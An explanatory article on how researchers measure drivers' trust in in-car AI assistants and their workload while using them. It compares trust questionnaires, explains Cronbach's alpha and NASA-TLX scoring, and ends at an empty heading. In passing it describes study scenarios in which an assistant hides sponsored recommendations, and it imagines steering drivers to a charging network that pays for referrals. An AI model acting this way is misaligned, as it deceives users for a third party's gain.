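# How trust and workload are measured in people who use AI assistants in vehicles

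## What do trust and workload mean when someone uses an AI assistant in a vehicle?

An in-car assistant is software that answers spoken questions or carries out spoken requests from a driver or passenger. Carmakers and researchers judge these assistants partly by asking the people who use them. Two of the main things they ask about are trust, roughly how far a person expects the assistant to help, and workload, the combined effort of driving and using the assistant. Researchers use both words more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

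Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, give the example of a driver who asks for a route to a Mr Bergheim, whose address is in an email, and for a stop at a fast charger if the battery will drop below 10%. The assistant searches the contacts, extracts the address, checks the battery, looks for a charger and starts the navigation. The full answer arrives after 45 seconds and includes a charging stop that adds six minutes.

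To go along with this, the driver must believe that the assistant picked the right Bergheim and the right email, that its battery estimate is sound, and that the charger exists and works. Checking any of that at motorway speed is hard. The exchange also takes effort, because the driver has to phrase the request, wait, take in the answer and decide whether six minutes is acceptable while steering.

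### The assistants and the people who use them

Mercedes-Benz introduced Linguatronic, a voice-controlled hands-free phone system, in 1996. According to a review in *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025), most in-vehicle systems still relied on memorised phrases that each triggered one function. With such a system, the driver would probably have to find Bergheim's address first and then give several separate commands. Newer assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. These assistants accept free wording and follow-up questions, and the more advanced ones split a request into steps and call other software for each.

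Several carmakers now offer AI assistants or have announced them. GM (2026) announced in April that Google's Gemini would come to about four million eligible vehicles in the United States. By August the rollout had begun, and GM was planning its own assistant to run alongside Gemini (Walford, 2026, *GM to Build It’s Own AI in-Dash Assistant*). BMW planned to put an assistant with Amazon's Alexa+ technology into its iX3 in Germany and the United States from the second half of 2026 (BMW Group, *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction*). Drivers can also use an assistant through a phone. Gemini has run on Apple CarPlay since November 2026. It can search a user's emails with permission, but the driver has to press an icon to start it (Dnistran, *Google’s Gemini AI Assistant Now Works On Apple CarPlay*).

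A phone app and an integrated assistant may have access to quite different information. In Carscoops' *Your Car's New AI Assistant Is Very Friendly* (2026), the analyst Paul Waatti contrasts a generic chatbot with an assistant that can access the car's charge level, route and maintenance status. Without the charge level, an assistant cannot work out whether the Bergheim trip needs a charging stop.

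The person using the assistant may or may not be driving. The standards body SAE grades vehicle automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), and *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes what each level means for the person in the driver's seat. At Levels 0 to 2, that person is driving, even when the car steers and keeps its distance, because they must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, they can stop watching the road while the system is on, but must take over when it issues a request. At Levels 4 and 5, they are a passenger. Because passengers can give the assistant's answer their full attention, unlike drivers, their workload scores are weak evidence about drivers.

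Automation also makes it less clear what the person is rating. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (Hardin, 2026) stresses that the assistant is usually separate from the system that drives the car. The assistant's explanations of a manoeuvre may be based only on outside observation. Trust in the assistant and trust in the driving system are therefore separate attitudes, even when one voice appears to speak for both.

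### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*, which defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An "agent" here is a machine or another person acting on someone's behalf. The charging request involves both uncertainty and vulnerability, because the driver cannot see which email the address came from and a bad choice of charger could leave the car stranded. Asking the assistant for a joke involves very little of either, so researchers can learn little about this kind of trust from a rating given after only a joke.

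Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of this sequence. The driver relies on the assistant when they follow its route, but not when they ignore the route or look up the address by hand.

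Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Lee and See point out that people sometimes trust a machine but leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. For example, a driver in a crowded roundabout may trust the assistant completely and ask it nothing. A driver who has 12% battery left and doesn't know where the next charger is may follow a suggestion they doubt. Walker and colleagues therefore call for separate measures of trust, the intention to rely and reliance itself.

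Trustworthiness is how far the assistant deserves trust, regardless of how much anyone trusts it. A driver who trusts the assistant more than it deserves may skip a quick glance and miss that it has chosen the wrong town called Bergheim. Most researchers in the field therefore aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the assistant's performance, and do not treat a higher trust score as an improvement in itself.

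Some of the driver's attitude is in place before the first request. Hoff and Bashir, in a model that much of the automotive literature has adopted, separate three layers:

- **Dispositional trust** is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It is fairly stable, and it varies with age, culture and personality.
- **Situational trust** belongs to a particular moment. It depends on things like the weather, the road and how confident the driver feels about managing alone.
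- **Learned trust** comes from experience. Its initial part forms before first use, from reviews, friends or the manual, and its dynamic part forms during use.

Learned trust can change quickly. Walker and colleagues describe an on-road study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, for the first time. They drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. The study was small and the technology was much simpler than an AI assistant, but if trust in assistants develops similarly, a single laboratory session would measure it while it was still rising.

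Walker and colleagues also think the model needs revising. They argue that the particular events that form situational trust also build learned trust, and that researchers have used the two terms interchangeably. They prefer a simpler split between expectations before use and adjustment during use. Their objection seems fair for in-car assistants, because when a driver rates the assistant just after one successful charging stop, it is very hard to tell how much of the rating reflects that stop and how much reflects the assistant in general.

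Trust can also be divided by the qualities a person trusts the assistant to have. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, a 2026 paper on automated vehicles, lists capability, predictability, safety and dependability among the things users judge, and transparency among the foundations of trust. For an assistant, these reduce to reliability, safety, predictability and transparency. An assistant is reliable if it consistently gets requests right, such as by finding the right Bergheim, the right address and a working fast charger. It is safe if using it does not lead to harm, for example because it planned a stop with too little charge in reserve or gave a long reply in the middle of a merge. It is predictable if the driver can anticipate what it will do, for instance that it will add a charger below 10% and never reroute unasked. It is transparent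 if the driver can tell what it is doing and why, including where the address came from and what the detour costs.

An assistant can do well on one of these facets and poorly on another. If it always chose the nearest charger, however slow, it would be predictable but would still fail to do what the user asked. An assistant that was always right but never said what it was doing would be reliable but opaque. An average across all four facets can hide either pattern.

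The four facets also have no obvious place for purpose, one of the grounds for trust that Lee and See identify. They group these grounds into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Reliability and predictability fall under performance, and transparency bears mostly on process. Carscoops reports that carmakers see assistants as a channel for selling software and subscriptions, and a driver who wonders whose interest a suggested stop serves is doubting the assistant's purpose. A questionnaire limited to the four facets could easily miss that doubt.

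### Workload and distraction

Workload covers both driving and using the assistant, so the same charging request adds to a low workload on an empty road and a high one in heavy rain. The mental part, called cognitive load, includes wording the request, remembering the 10% condition and judging the answer. The physical part is small when the user and assistant communicate by speech, but it is rarely zero because, for example, the CarPlay user still has to reach for the icon. The best-known workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, includes questions about both.

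Distraction is the diversion of attention from driving to another activity. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the usual visual, manual and cognitive kinds. The researchers work at the consultancy Exponent and at Google, which makes Gemini Live, the assistant they tested. Looking at a map of chargers is visual distraction, tapping one is manual, and working out whether six more minutes will make you late is cognitive. Workload and distraction overlap but are different. A driver in a snowstorm with the assistant switched off has a high workload but is not distracted by the assistant, while someone chatting to it on a quiet road may feel almost no effort as their attention drifts.

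The case for speech rests largely on the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory. It holds that people have several partly separate supplies of attention, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same one. Driving depends heavily on the eyes and hands. A map of chargers on a screen also requires the eyes, while the driver can hear a spoken answer and reply by voice. Bond and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 vehicles in everyday use in which glances away from the road of 1.7 seconds or longer significantly raised the risk of an accident.

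The separation is only partial, because understanding a sentence and understanding what the lorry ahead is about to do both need the driver's thought. Talking also takes attention, and in the experiments that Monk and colleagues review, conversation slows drivers' reactions to hazards and interferes most while the driver is speaking. But large studies of everyday driving have found no rise in crashes during conversations, which the team thinks is probably because drivers slow down, leave more room or pause the conversation. Speech also does not persist, as Kirmayr and colleagues mention, so a driver who misses "six minutes" has to ask again or look at the screen.

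Free conversation reduces workload because the driver no longer has to remember fixed commands, but it also adds workload because taking turns is slower than giving a single command. Bond and colleagues note that some drivers prefer short commands for that reason.

### From an idea to a number

Nobody can directly observe trust or the feeling of effort. To measure either, researchers first define it, then write questions that people who feel more of it should answer differently from people who feel less. People usually answer on a rating scale, for example from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree", and the average across questions is the score. This method is called self-report because it relies on what people say about themselves.

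A usable questionnaire must be consistent, meaning it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Lee and See quote figures for an older questionnaire about trust in other people. Agreement between answers to its different questions was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect, and people's scores seven months apart correlated at 0.56. The second figure is hard to interpret because some people may really have become more or less trusting in the meantime.

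A measure also needs validity, which means it has to measure what its designers intend. Questions about trust could give very consistent results and still measure how much people like the assistant's voice. Walker and colleagues treat validity as the main criterion for any trust measure and warn in particular against confusing trust with acceptance or comfort.

Scores are most useful when compared with each other. In a within-subject design, every participant tries every version. Bond and colleagues, for example, had 40 people each drive with no assistant, with a scripted one and with one based on ChatGPT. This design largely cancels out dispositional trust, because someone who trusts all machines will tend to rate every version generously. But experience with one version can affect the rating of the next, so researchers commonly vary the order.

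Those 40 people drove a simulator, a mock-up of a car with a computer-generated road. Simulators let researchers present the same hazard to everyone without danger. But they also remove much of the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition, because the driver can't really run out of charge on the way to Mr Bergheim.

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden human plays part of the system, for example by choosing the assistant's replies. This lets researchers test an assistant that no one has built yet, but participants are reacting to a human's timing and judgement. Hardin argues that simulator studies of this kind have not supported accurate conclusions about one risk, the effect on occupants of the gap between the information an assistant appears to have about the car's driving and the information it actually has.

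The size of a difference between versions needs a common unit, and the usual one is the effect size, the difference divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread). About 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. For within-subject studies many researchers take each person's difference between two versions and compute

$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean of the differences}}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}}$$

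If trust ratings rise by 0.4 points on average and the standard deviation of the individual changes is 1 point, then $d_z$ is 0.4. In a study with 45 participants, Kirmayr and colleagues compared an assistant that reported its progress with one that stayed silent until the end. They found a $d_z$ of 0.38 for trust and 1.01 for perceived speed.

A $d_z$ can't be compared directly with an effect size that uses the spread between people. If ratings of both versions are equally spread out and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.8, the same average rise gives a $d_z$ about 1.6 times as large as the effect size based on the spread between people. Anyone comparing effect sizes across studies has to check which standard deviation each team used.

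## How is trust turned into a score?

The trust questionnaire that automation researchers use most dates from 2000. Jian, Bisantz and Drury grouped words that people connect with trust into clusters and used these to write 12 statements. Drivers rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system".

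To get a single score, researchers subtract each unfavourable rating from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust, and then average all 12. A driver who answers 5 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gets

$$\frac{7 \times 5 + 5 \times (8 - 2)}{12} = \frac{65}{12} \approx 5.4$$

Most trust questionnaires work this way. They differ in the statements that go into the average, and so in what a 5.4 means.

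The Jian scale is popular more out of habit than because it was carefully constructed. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found at least 100 reports that used it unaltered. But expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires, found that it met only six of 13 quality guidelines (*Trust in Automation*, 2025). Its creators did not define trust. They tested single words on participants, but it is unclear whether they tested the finished statements.

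### From twelve questions to three, and to nineteen

The 12-statement Jian scale is too long to give a driver after every exchange. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a shorter version. In two online studies, 540 people read a short story about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant that recommends phone plans, then filled in the Jian scale. The team compared how well each statement tracked the rest of the scale and people's stated intention to use the system, and kept three. These cover confidence in the assistant, its reliability and overall trust ("I can trust the AI assistant"). The average of the three ratings is the score on the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS).

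Two further studies tested the short form on the phone-plan assistant. People who read that it had once recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data gave it 2.66 on average, compared with 5.22 from people who read that its advice had been good. When the story instead had the assistant put sponsored plans at the top of its list without saying so, trust averaged 2.92, compared with 5.30 for an honest assistant. None of the three statements mentions honesty, so the S-TIAS score can fall when an assistant is dishonest, but it can't show that dishonesty was the cause. If a carmaker's assistant steered drivers to a charging network that paid for the referrals, the carmaker would see the score fall but would have to find out why some other way.

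These participants read stories on a screen and only reported what they would do. Kirmayr and colleagues used the S-TIAS in a car mock-up. They gave it to participants once for each version of their assistant, after four tasks, because they wanted them to judge the assistant as a whole rather than its response to one request.

Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, published in 2019, is longer and does begin with a definition. Körber describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions, in the expectation that it will do something important to the user. The questionnaire has 19 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5, in six components:

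- reliability and competence, with six statements ("The system works reliably");
- understanding and predictability, with four ("The system state was always clear to me");
- propensity to trust, with three ("Automated systems generally work well");
- familiarity, with two ("I have already used similar systems");
- the developers' intentions, with two ("The developers are trustworthy");
- trust itself, with two ("I can rely on the system").

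Researchers reverse the ratings of unfavourable statements by subtracting them from 6, then average each component separately. Körber considers a total across all 19 statements hard to interpret. The statements on propensity and familiarity describe the person and their past, so two drivers who think equally well of the assistant can get different totals because one has used more machines. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) credits Körber with eight of the 13 guidelines and points out that two of the statements were added to the questionnaire only after the statistical analysis.

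Some of the statements also assume that the respondent has already seen the system work. In *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance*, Kim and Park (2025) gave Körber's questionnaire to 45 experienced drivers before and after they read a GPT-4-based system's answers to three road emergencies. The drivers did not drive during the study. Trust rose, but the drivers had seen none of the system's answers when they first filled in the questionnaire, so they had no basis for rating a statement such as "I was able to understand why things happened". Part of the rise may therefore reflect people replacing a guess with a judgement.

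### Questionnaires for moments, missions, colleagues and speech

Drivers usually complete both the Jian scale and Körber's at the end of a session, so they have to combine many moments into one rating. Holthausen argued in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* that trust in a particular situation needs its own measure because different factors influence it. The STS-AD has six statements, which people rate from 1 to 7 just after an event. One is "The situation was risky", and another asks whether the person would have performed better than the automated vehicle. Researchers reverse the scores for unfavourable statements and average all six. One statement is about whether the vehicle performs well enough for the person to do something else, such as read. This statement suits passengers, but a driver who has to supervise the car shouldn't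 be reading, however much they trust it.

The Institute for Defense Analyses developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) because it wanted a validated measure for automated military systems. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) describes the test's nine statements, which are divided into two parts, understanding and performance. Respondents rate from 1 to 7 whether, for example, they understand the system's limitations or its responses rarely surprise them. Researchers average the ratings for each part separately. A driver who knows what the assistant can't do may score high on understanding and low on performance, and an overall average would hide that difference. Hardin lists TOAST and Holthausen's scale among the instruments that researchers could use to study agents in automated vehicles.

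McAllister's 1995 questionnaire asked managers and professionals about a colleague and separated two grounds for trusting that person. Cognition-based trust rests on evidence of competence and responsibility, such as a track record that gives no reason for doubt. Affect-based trust rests on an emotional bond, such as the belief that the colleague will want to listen to one's difficulties at work. Respondents rate 11 statements on a seven-point scale, and the score for each kind of trust is the average of its ratings. Researchers who study assistants replace the colleague with the assistant. The cognition-based statements apply fairly well to an assistant, but a driver may not know how to rate a statement about whether the navigation system cares.

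Speech researchers have their own questionnaire, the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI), which Hone and Graham published in 2000. Its 34 statements, rated on a seven-point scale, form six subscales: the accuracy of the system's responses, likeability, cognitive demand, annoyance, speed, and habitability, which is roughly whether the user knows what to say and what the system is doing. A typical statement is "The system is accurate." No subscale is called trust, but several of the accuracy statements would fit in Körber's reliability component.

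Rege, Currano and colleagues (2024), in *Talking with Your Car*, adapted the six SASSI themes for a conversational assistant in a mock-up of a fully automated vehicle. Their 12 participants, who took part in pairs as passengers, discussed the themes in a 45-minute brainstorming session, so the study produced comments rather than scores. The researchers had asked them to ignore delays and occasional mistakes in the assistant's replies, which makes it hard to learn much from their views on its speed and accuracy.

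Many researchers skip all of these and write one question of their own. Studies of trust in AI often rely on a single question or a home-made questionnaire (Scharowski and colleagues, 2025). A single question is quick, and may be the only practical choice when someone has to answer a dozen times in an hour. In *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), passengers in a virtual-reality ride answered one question about trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, after each of 12 events.

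That item measured trust in the agent's decision to speak at once, wait or stay silent. In *Beyond Voice Assistants* (2024), an on-road study of NOMI, a small robot assistant on the dashboard, drivers used a single item, scored from 1 to 5, to rate how far they trusted the assistant's responses. The averages in the two conditions were 2.6 and 4.3. The researchers had taken the item from work on automated driving, where it concerned trust in the driving system. Because one study measured trust in the timing of speech and the other measured trust in its content, comparing their scores would make little sense even after converting them to the same range.

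### Which facets the scores leave out

The table shows whether each questionnaire covers the four facets of trust in an assistant: reliability, safety, predictability and transparency. "Yes" means at least one statement is directly about the facet. "Partly" means a statement touches on the facet or covers it for only one situation.

| Questionnaire | Items | Reliability | Safety | Predictability | Transparency | Other content |
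|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury | 12 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Honesty, suspicion, familiarity |
| S-TIAS | 3 | Yes | No | No | No | Confidence, overall trust |
| Körber | 19 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Developers' intentions, familiarity, propensity to trust |
| Situational Trust Scale | 6 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Comparison with one's own driving |
| TOAST | 9 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Help with the user's goals |
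| McAllister | 11 | Yes | No | No | No | Care and emotional closeness |
| SASSI | 34 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Liking, annoyance, effort, speed |
| Single trust item | 1 | No | No | No | No | Overall trust, or whatever the wording names |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Körber's item "The developers take my well-being seriously" could count as safety, but it concerns the developers' motives, and well-meaning developers can still build an unsafe system.

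Safety is the facet most often missing from the questionnaires. Jian covers it as harmful outcomes in general, and the situational scale covers it as unsafe manoeuvres by an automated vehicle. None of the questionnaires has a statement about the danger most specific to an assistant, which is that it starts a long reply while the driver is merging. The S-TIAS, the easiest questionnaire to use in a car, has no statements about predictability or transparency.

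Researchers fill some of the gaps with user-experience questionnaires. The UEQ+ is a set of short subscales from which a team picks the ones it needs. People answer by choosing a point from −3 to +3 between two opposite descriptions. Kirmayr and colleagues used its Dependability subscale, which covers perceived control and predictability, and a Risk Handling subscale, which covers the ability to detect and deal with risks. Together with the S-TIAS, these subscales cover reliability, predictability and, at least in part, safety.

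The experiment varied transparency, but that set still does not include it. The team could test whether progress reports raised trust, but did not directly ask participants in any questionnaire whether they had known what the assistant was doing. Giving participants that knowledge is the most obvious way the reports might have raised trust.

Borrowed subscales also need to keep their own names. If an assistant fails in the same way every time, a driver can rightly rate it high for predictability and low for trust. Walker and colleagues ask researchers not to mix trust with related ideas such as comfort, and averaging these two ratings would make the same mistake.

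### Cronbach's alpha

Asking several questions helps because every answer contains some error. A driver misreads a statement or hesitates between 4 and 5. If these slips are independent, they partly cancel out in the average. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how much of the variation in people's average scores is free of this kind of error. When the questions all vary by about the same amount, it is

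$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where $k$ is the number of questions and $r$ is the average correlation between them. Alpha therefore rises when the questions agree more closely, but also when there are simply more of them. In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, the 12 statements of the Jian scale had an alpha of 0.94, which requires an average correlation of only about 0.57. Three questions that correlated at 0.57 would have an alpha of 0.80.

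To find the correlation behind a published alpha, one can turn the formula round:

$$r = \frac{\alpha}{k - (k-1)\,\alpha}$$

For three questions, an alpha of 0.84 gives

$$r = \frac{0.84}{3 - 2 \times 0.84} = \frac{0.84}{1.32} \approx 0.64$$

and an alpha of 0.97 gives

$$r = \frac{0.97}{3 - 2 \times 0.97} = \frac{0.97}{1.06} \approx 0.92$$

Studies of in-car agents have produced both kinds of figure. The 0.97 is the alpha of the three trust questions that Hamid and colleagues asked after each set of rides. At a correlation of 0.92, the three questions give nearly the same information. With $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $\alpha = r$, so one question alone would have a consistency of about 0.92, and the other two add only 0.05. At a correlation of 0.64, going from one question to three raises consistency from 0.64 to 0.84, which justifies the time the driver spends answering two more questions.

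The lower alpha of 0.84 is not necessarily the worse result, because questions that agree less may cover more aspects of trust. People who answer three adjacent questions in a hurry may also tick the same number each time, which raises alpha without improving the score.

Alpha also depends on who is in the sample. McGrath and colleagues report 0.97 for the S-TIAS too, but half the people in that calculation had read about a good assistant and half about a bad one. The difference between the two groups makes all three answers rise and fall together, which raises alpha. Calculated from the averages and standard deviations in their first test of the S-TIAS, alpha would be roughly 0.94 among people who had read the same story. It should be lower still in a study where everyone uses one decent assistant, if opinions differ less.

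A high Cronbach's alpha shows that drivers' answers to the different questions were correlated at one sitting, but not that a driver would give the same answers next week or that the questions measure trust.

### Two questionnaires for one warning system

Researchers can check a questionnaire's validity by giving the same people a second one that should measure the same thing. Graichen and Graichen (2023), in *Measuring User Trust in an in-Vehicle Information System*, did this with 33 people, mostly psychology and human factors students, in a driving simulator. The route through a simulated part of Munich had 24 junctions, with a right turn at 16 of them. An algorithm used speed and acceleration to predict right turns. When it predicted one, a tablet on the centre console warned that a cyclist might be riding straight on across the car's path. The system did not talk, and drivers could not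 ask it anything.

After the drive, everyone filled in Körber's questionnaire and an eight-item questionnaire by Dolinek and Wintersberger on situational trust in AI systems. Several statements in the eight-item questionnaire closely match those in Holthausen's scale, but refer to "the system" instead of the automated vehicle. To compare the two questionnaires, Graichen and Graichen used Körber's components on trust and the system's perceived trustworthiness, and left out familiarity and propensity to trust. The scores from the two questionnaires correlated at 0.69.

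A correlation of 0.69 is fairly close agreement. Drivers who reported more trust in the warning system on one questionnaire mostly did so on the other, which would be unlikely if either set of answers were mainly noise. But squaring 0.69 gives 0.48, so each score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. With only 33 people, the correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.84.

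Some of the shortfall from 1 comes from random error in both questionnaires. Psychologists estimate what the correlation would be without it by dividing by the square root of the product of the two alphas. Graichen and Graichen don't give alphas for their sample, but if both were 0.85, the result would be

$$\frac{0.69}{\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.85}} \approx 0.81$$

On that assumption, the questionnaires measure closely related but different attitudes, which fits their wording. Körber's statements are about the system in general, while Dolinek and Wintersberger's refer to "this situation". It isn't clear which of the 16 right turns a driver would have had in mind at the end of the route.

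Graichen and Graichen also report that Körber's questionnaire gave slightly more positive results, with 62.91 of 95 possible points against 31.63 of 56 on the other questionnaire. But nobody can score zero on either, because the lowest answer to each question is 1. The average answer was 3.3 on Körber's scale, which has a midpoint of 3, and just under 4 on the other, which has a midpoint of 4. The drivers were therefore mildly positive by Körber's measure and neutral by the other. A company aiming for a score above the midpoint would have passed or failed depending on which questionnaire it used.

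The correlation doesn't fully support the conclusion that both questionnaires "appear to be suitable for measuring trust." The same people answered both in one sitting, so a general liking for the system, or a habit of ticking high numbers, would raise both scores. Everyone also drove with the same warning system, so the study couldn't show whether either score falls when the system gets worse. The phone-plan stories are more informative on that point, because trust dropped by more than one and a half standard deviations when the assistant performed badly or hid its sponsors. For a talking assistant in a moving car, researchers would want to use two questionnaires and compare at least two versions of the assistant that differ in a known way.

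### Disputes about what the scores mean

Gutzwiller and colleagues tested whether the Jian scale itself biases people's answers and found that it leans towards positive ratings. One familiar explanation for such a lean is that people tend to agree with whatever statement is in front of them, which inflates a score if most of the statements are favourable. The five reversed statements give the Jian scale some protection against this. A person who ticks 6 all the way down gets

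$$\frac{7 \times 6 + 5 \times (8 - 6)}{12} \approx 4.3$$

which is close to neutral. The same person gets a 6 on the S-TIAS, because all three of its statements are favourable.

The evidence from the phone-plan stories doesn't quite fit a simple pattern of inflation, however. The assistant that gave bad advice averaged 2.66 on the all-favourable short form and 3.45 on the full Jian scale, which a separate group filled in. The full scale's unfavourable statements may explain its higher score. Few people would call an assistant underhanded or expect it to injure them because it recommended a poor phone plan, so they reject those statements, and after reversal each rejection counts as trust. If that is right, the full scale overstates trust in any product that is incompetent but not deceptive or dangerous.

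A constant bias in a questionnaire does little harm in most experiments, because they compare scores. If two versions of an assistant both get half a point too much, the difference between them is still correct. But the bias is a problem for anyone who wants to conclude from a score above 4 that drivers trust an assistant.

A deeper objection is that subtracting from 8 assumes distrust is the exact opposite of trust. A driver may be confident that the assistant has found the right address but suspect that it chose the charging stop for the commission. If this driver gives high ratings to both the favourable and the unfavourable statements, the resulting score is near the middle of the scale, close to that of someone who has no opinion. Scharowski and colleagues say that research on people and AI has comparatively overlooked distrust.

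Statistical analyses give the objection some support. McGrath and colleagues found that answers to the Jian scale's favourable statements formed one group and answers to its unfavourable statements another, with "I am wary of the system" linked to both. Earlier analyses found much the same. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) has re-analysed older data on trust in machines, scoring trust and distrust separately.

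McGrath and colleagues reply that the split may be an artefact of wording, since people answer reversed statements less carefully. They also argue that the scale's high alpha suggests all 12 statements measure something similar, so they keep the single score. Their point about wording is a good one, but nobody can settle it with the Jian scale alone because all its distrust statements are also reversed.

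The argument from alpha is weaker. Suppose the five unfavourable statements correlate at 0.7 with each other, the seven favourable ones do the same, and the correlation between the two groups, after reverse-scoring, is only 0.4. The average over all 66 pairs is then 0.54, which gives an alpha of 0.93 for the 12 statements, almost exactly what McGrath and colleagues observed. Alpha can therefore be high even when the statements measure two distinct attitudes. Researchers can easily report an average score for each group as well as the overall average, unless they use the S-TIAS, which has no distrust statements.

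Questionnaires written for autopilots and alarms may also not suit an assistant that converses. In the simulator study by Bond and colleagues, drivers asked the ChatGPT-based assistant whether it enjoyed its job, what its hobbies were and whether it ever wished it could leave the car. "The system provides security" is an odd statement to rate for an assistant that people chat with in this way. In a car that steers itself, "the system" might also mean the voice, the driving software or the whole vehicle.

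Researchers usually remove this ambiguity by changing the wording, for instance from "the system" to "the AI assistant". However, *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how people use the Jian scale, cautions that altering the components of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it. A reworded version needs new evidence that answers to its questions are still consistent with one another and that scores still differ between better and worse assistants.

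Some of that evidence exists for the Jian scale and the S-TIAS, since scores on both differed between good and bad versions of an assistant that chats about phone plans. However, the people in those tests read about a conversation rather than having one. Graichen and Graichen cite work by Lankton and colleagues, which found that questionnaires modelled on trust between people predict better the more human a technology seems. On that view, neither tradition suits every assistant. A team testing one that only sets routes could stay with Körber's questions, while a team testing one that asks about the driver's day would have reason to add McAllister's.

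## How are mental and physical effort turned into a score?

Researchers use many different questionnaires to measure trust, but nearly all who measure workload use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which grew out of aviation research in the 1980s. For *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (2025), Babaei, Dingler and colleagues searched the proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, for papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured mental workload. All but two of the 270 papers they found used the NASA-TLX. Even so, scores from different studies are often not comparable, because researchers combine the answers in different ways.

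### Six ratings and fifteen choices

Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), treat workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. They collected ratings in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental and manual tasks to flight simulation, and looked for the ingredients that best tracked people's sense of workload. They dropped fatigue, which people treated as something separate, and stress, which overlapped with almost everything else. Six subscales remained, each with a single question:

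- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and looking the task took;
- physical demand: how much pushing, turning or other bodily activity it took;
- temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt;
- performance: how successful the person thinks they were;
- effort: how hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to do as well as they did;
- frustration: how irritated, discouraged or stressed they felt, as opposed to relaxed and content.

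People mark each answer on a line, and the researchers convert the mark to a number up to 100. Five of the lines run from low to high, but the performance line runs from good to poor, so a driver who is pleased with the result should give a low number. Hart and Staveland warn that the reversed direction confuses people who answer aloud, which is how a driver would have to answer while the car is moving.

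In the original procedure, the person also compares the six factors in pairs. For each pair, they choose the factor that contributed more to the workload of the task. Six factors make 15 pairs, and the number of times a person chooses a factor is its weight, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the weighted average

$$\frac{\sum w_i\, r_i}{15}$$

where $r_i$ is the rating of a factor and $w_i$ is its weight. The ratings take less than a minute and the choices at most two.

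Suppose a driver has just asked an assistant for the route to Mr Bergheim and answers as follows.

| | Mental | Physical | Temporal | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 60 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Weight | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The weighted score is

$$\frac{5 \times 60 + 0 \times 10 + 3 \times 40 + 2 \times 20 + 4 \times 50 + 1 \times 30}{15} = \frac{690}{15} = 46$$

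Many researchers skip the choices and simply average the six ratings. This "raw" score is

$$\frac{60 + 10 + 40 + 20 + 50 + 30}{6} = 35$$

Others ask only some of the questions. Kirmayr and colleagues used three of the six subscales in their study of progress reports. If a team averaged only mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, this driver would score about 43.

The driver's experience is the same in all three cases, but the scores differ by up to 11 points. If one study reported a raw score of 35 for its assistant and another reported a weighted score of 46 for a different assistant, a reader might conclude that the first was easier to use, even though the whole difference could come from how the scores were calculated. A comparison within one study is safer because the team scores every version in the same way.

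The weighted score is higher here because the driver chose the factors with high ratings as the main sources of workload. People don't always do that. In one of Hart and Staveland's tasks, keeping an unstable display under control, participants named physical demand as the main source of workload but rated it at only 26. The six ratings in the example could produce a weighted score from 23 to 47, depending on the 15 choices.

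Readers often can't find out which calculation a team used. Babaei and colleagues examined a random sample of 75 of the CHI papers. Fourteen reported using the raw score and two reported using weights, while most of the others didn't describe their scoring clearly enough to tell. Twenty calculated no overall score, and seven used seven-point scales. Only five mentioned whether people answered on paper or on a screen, although Hart and Staveland got ratings about seven points higher on a computer than on paper.

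### Are the weights worth the trouble?

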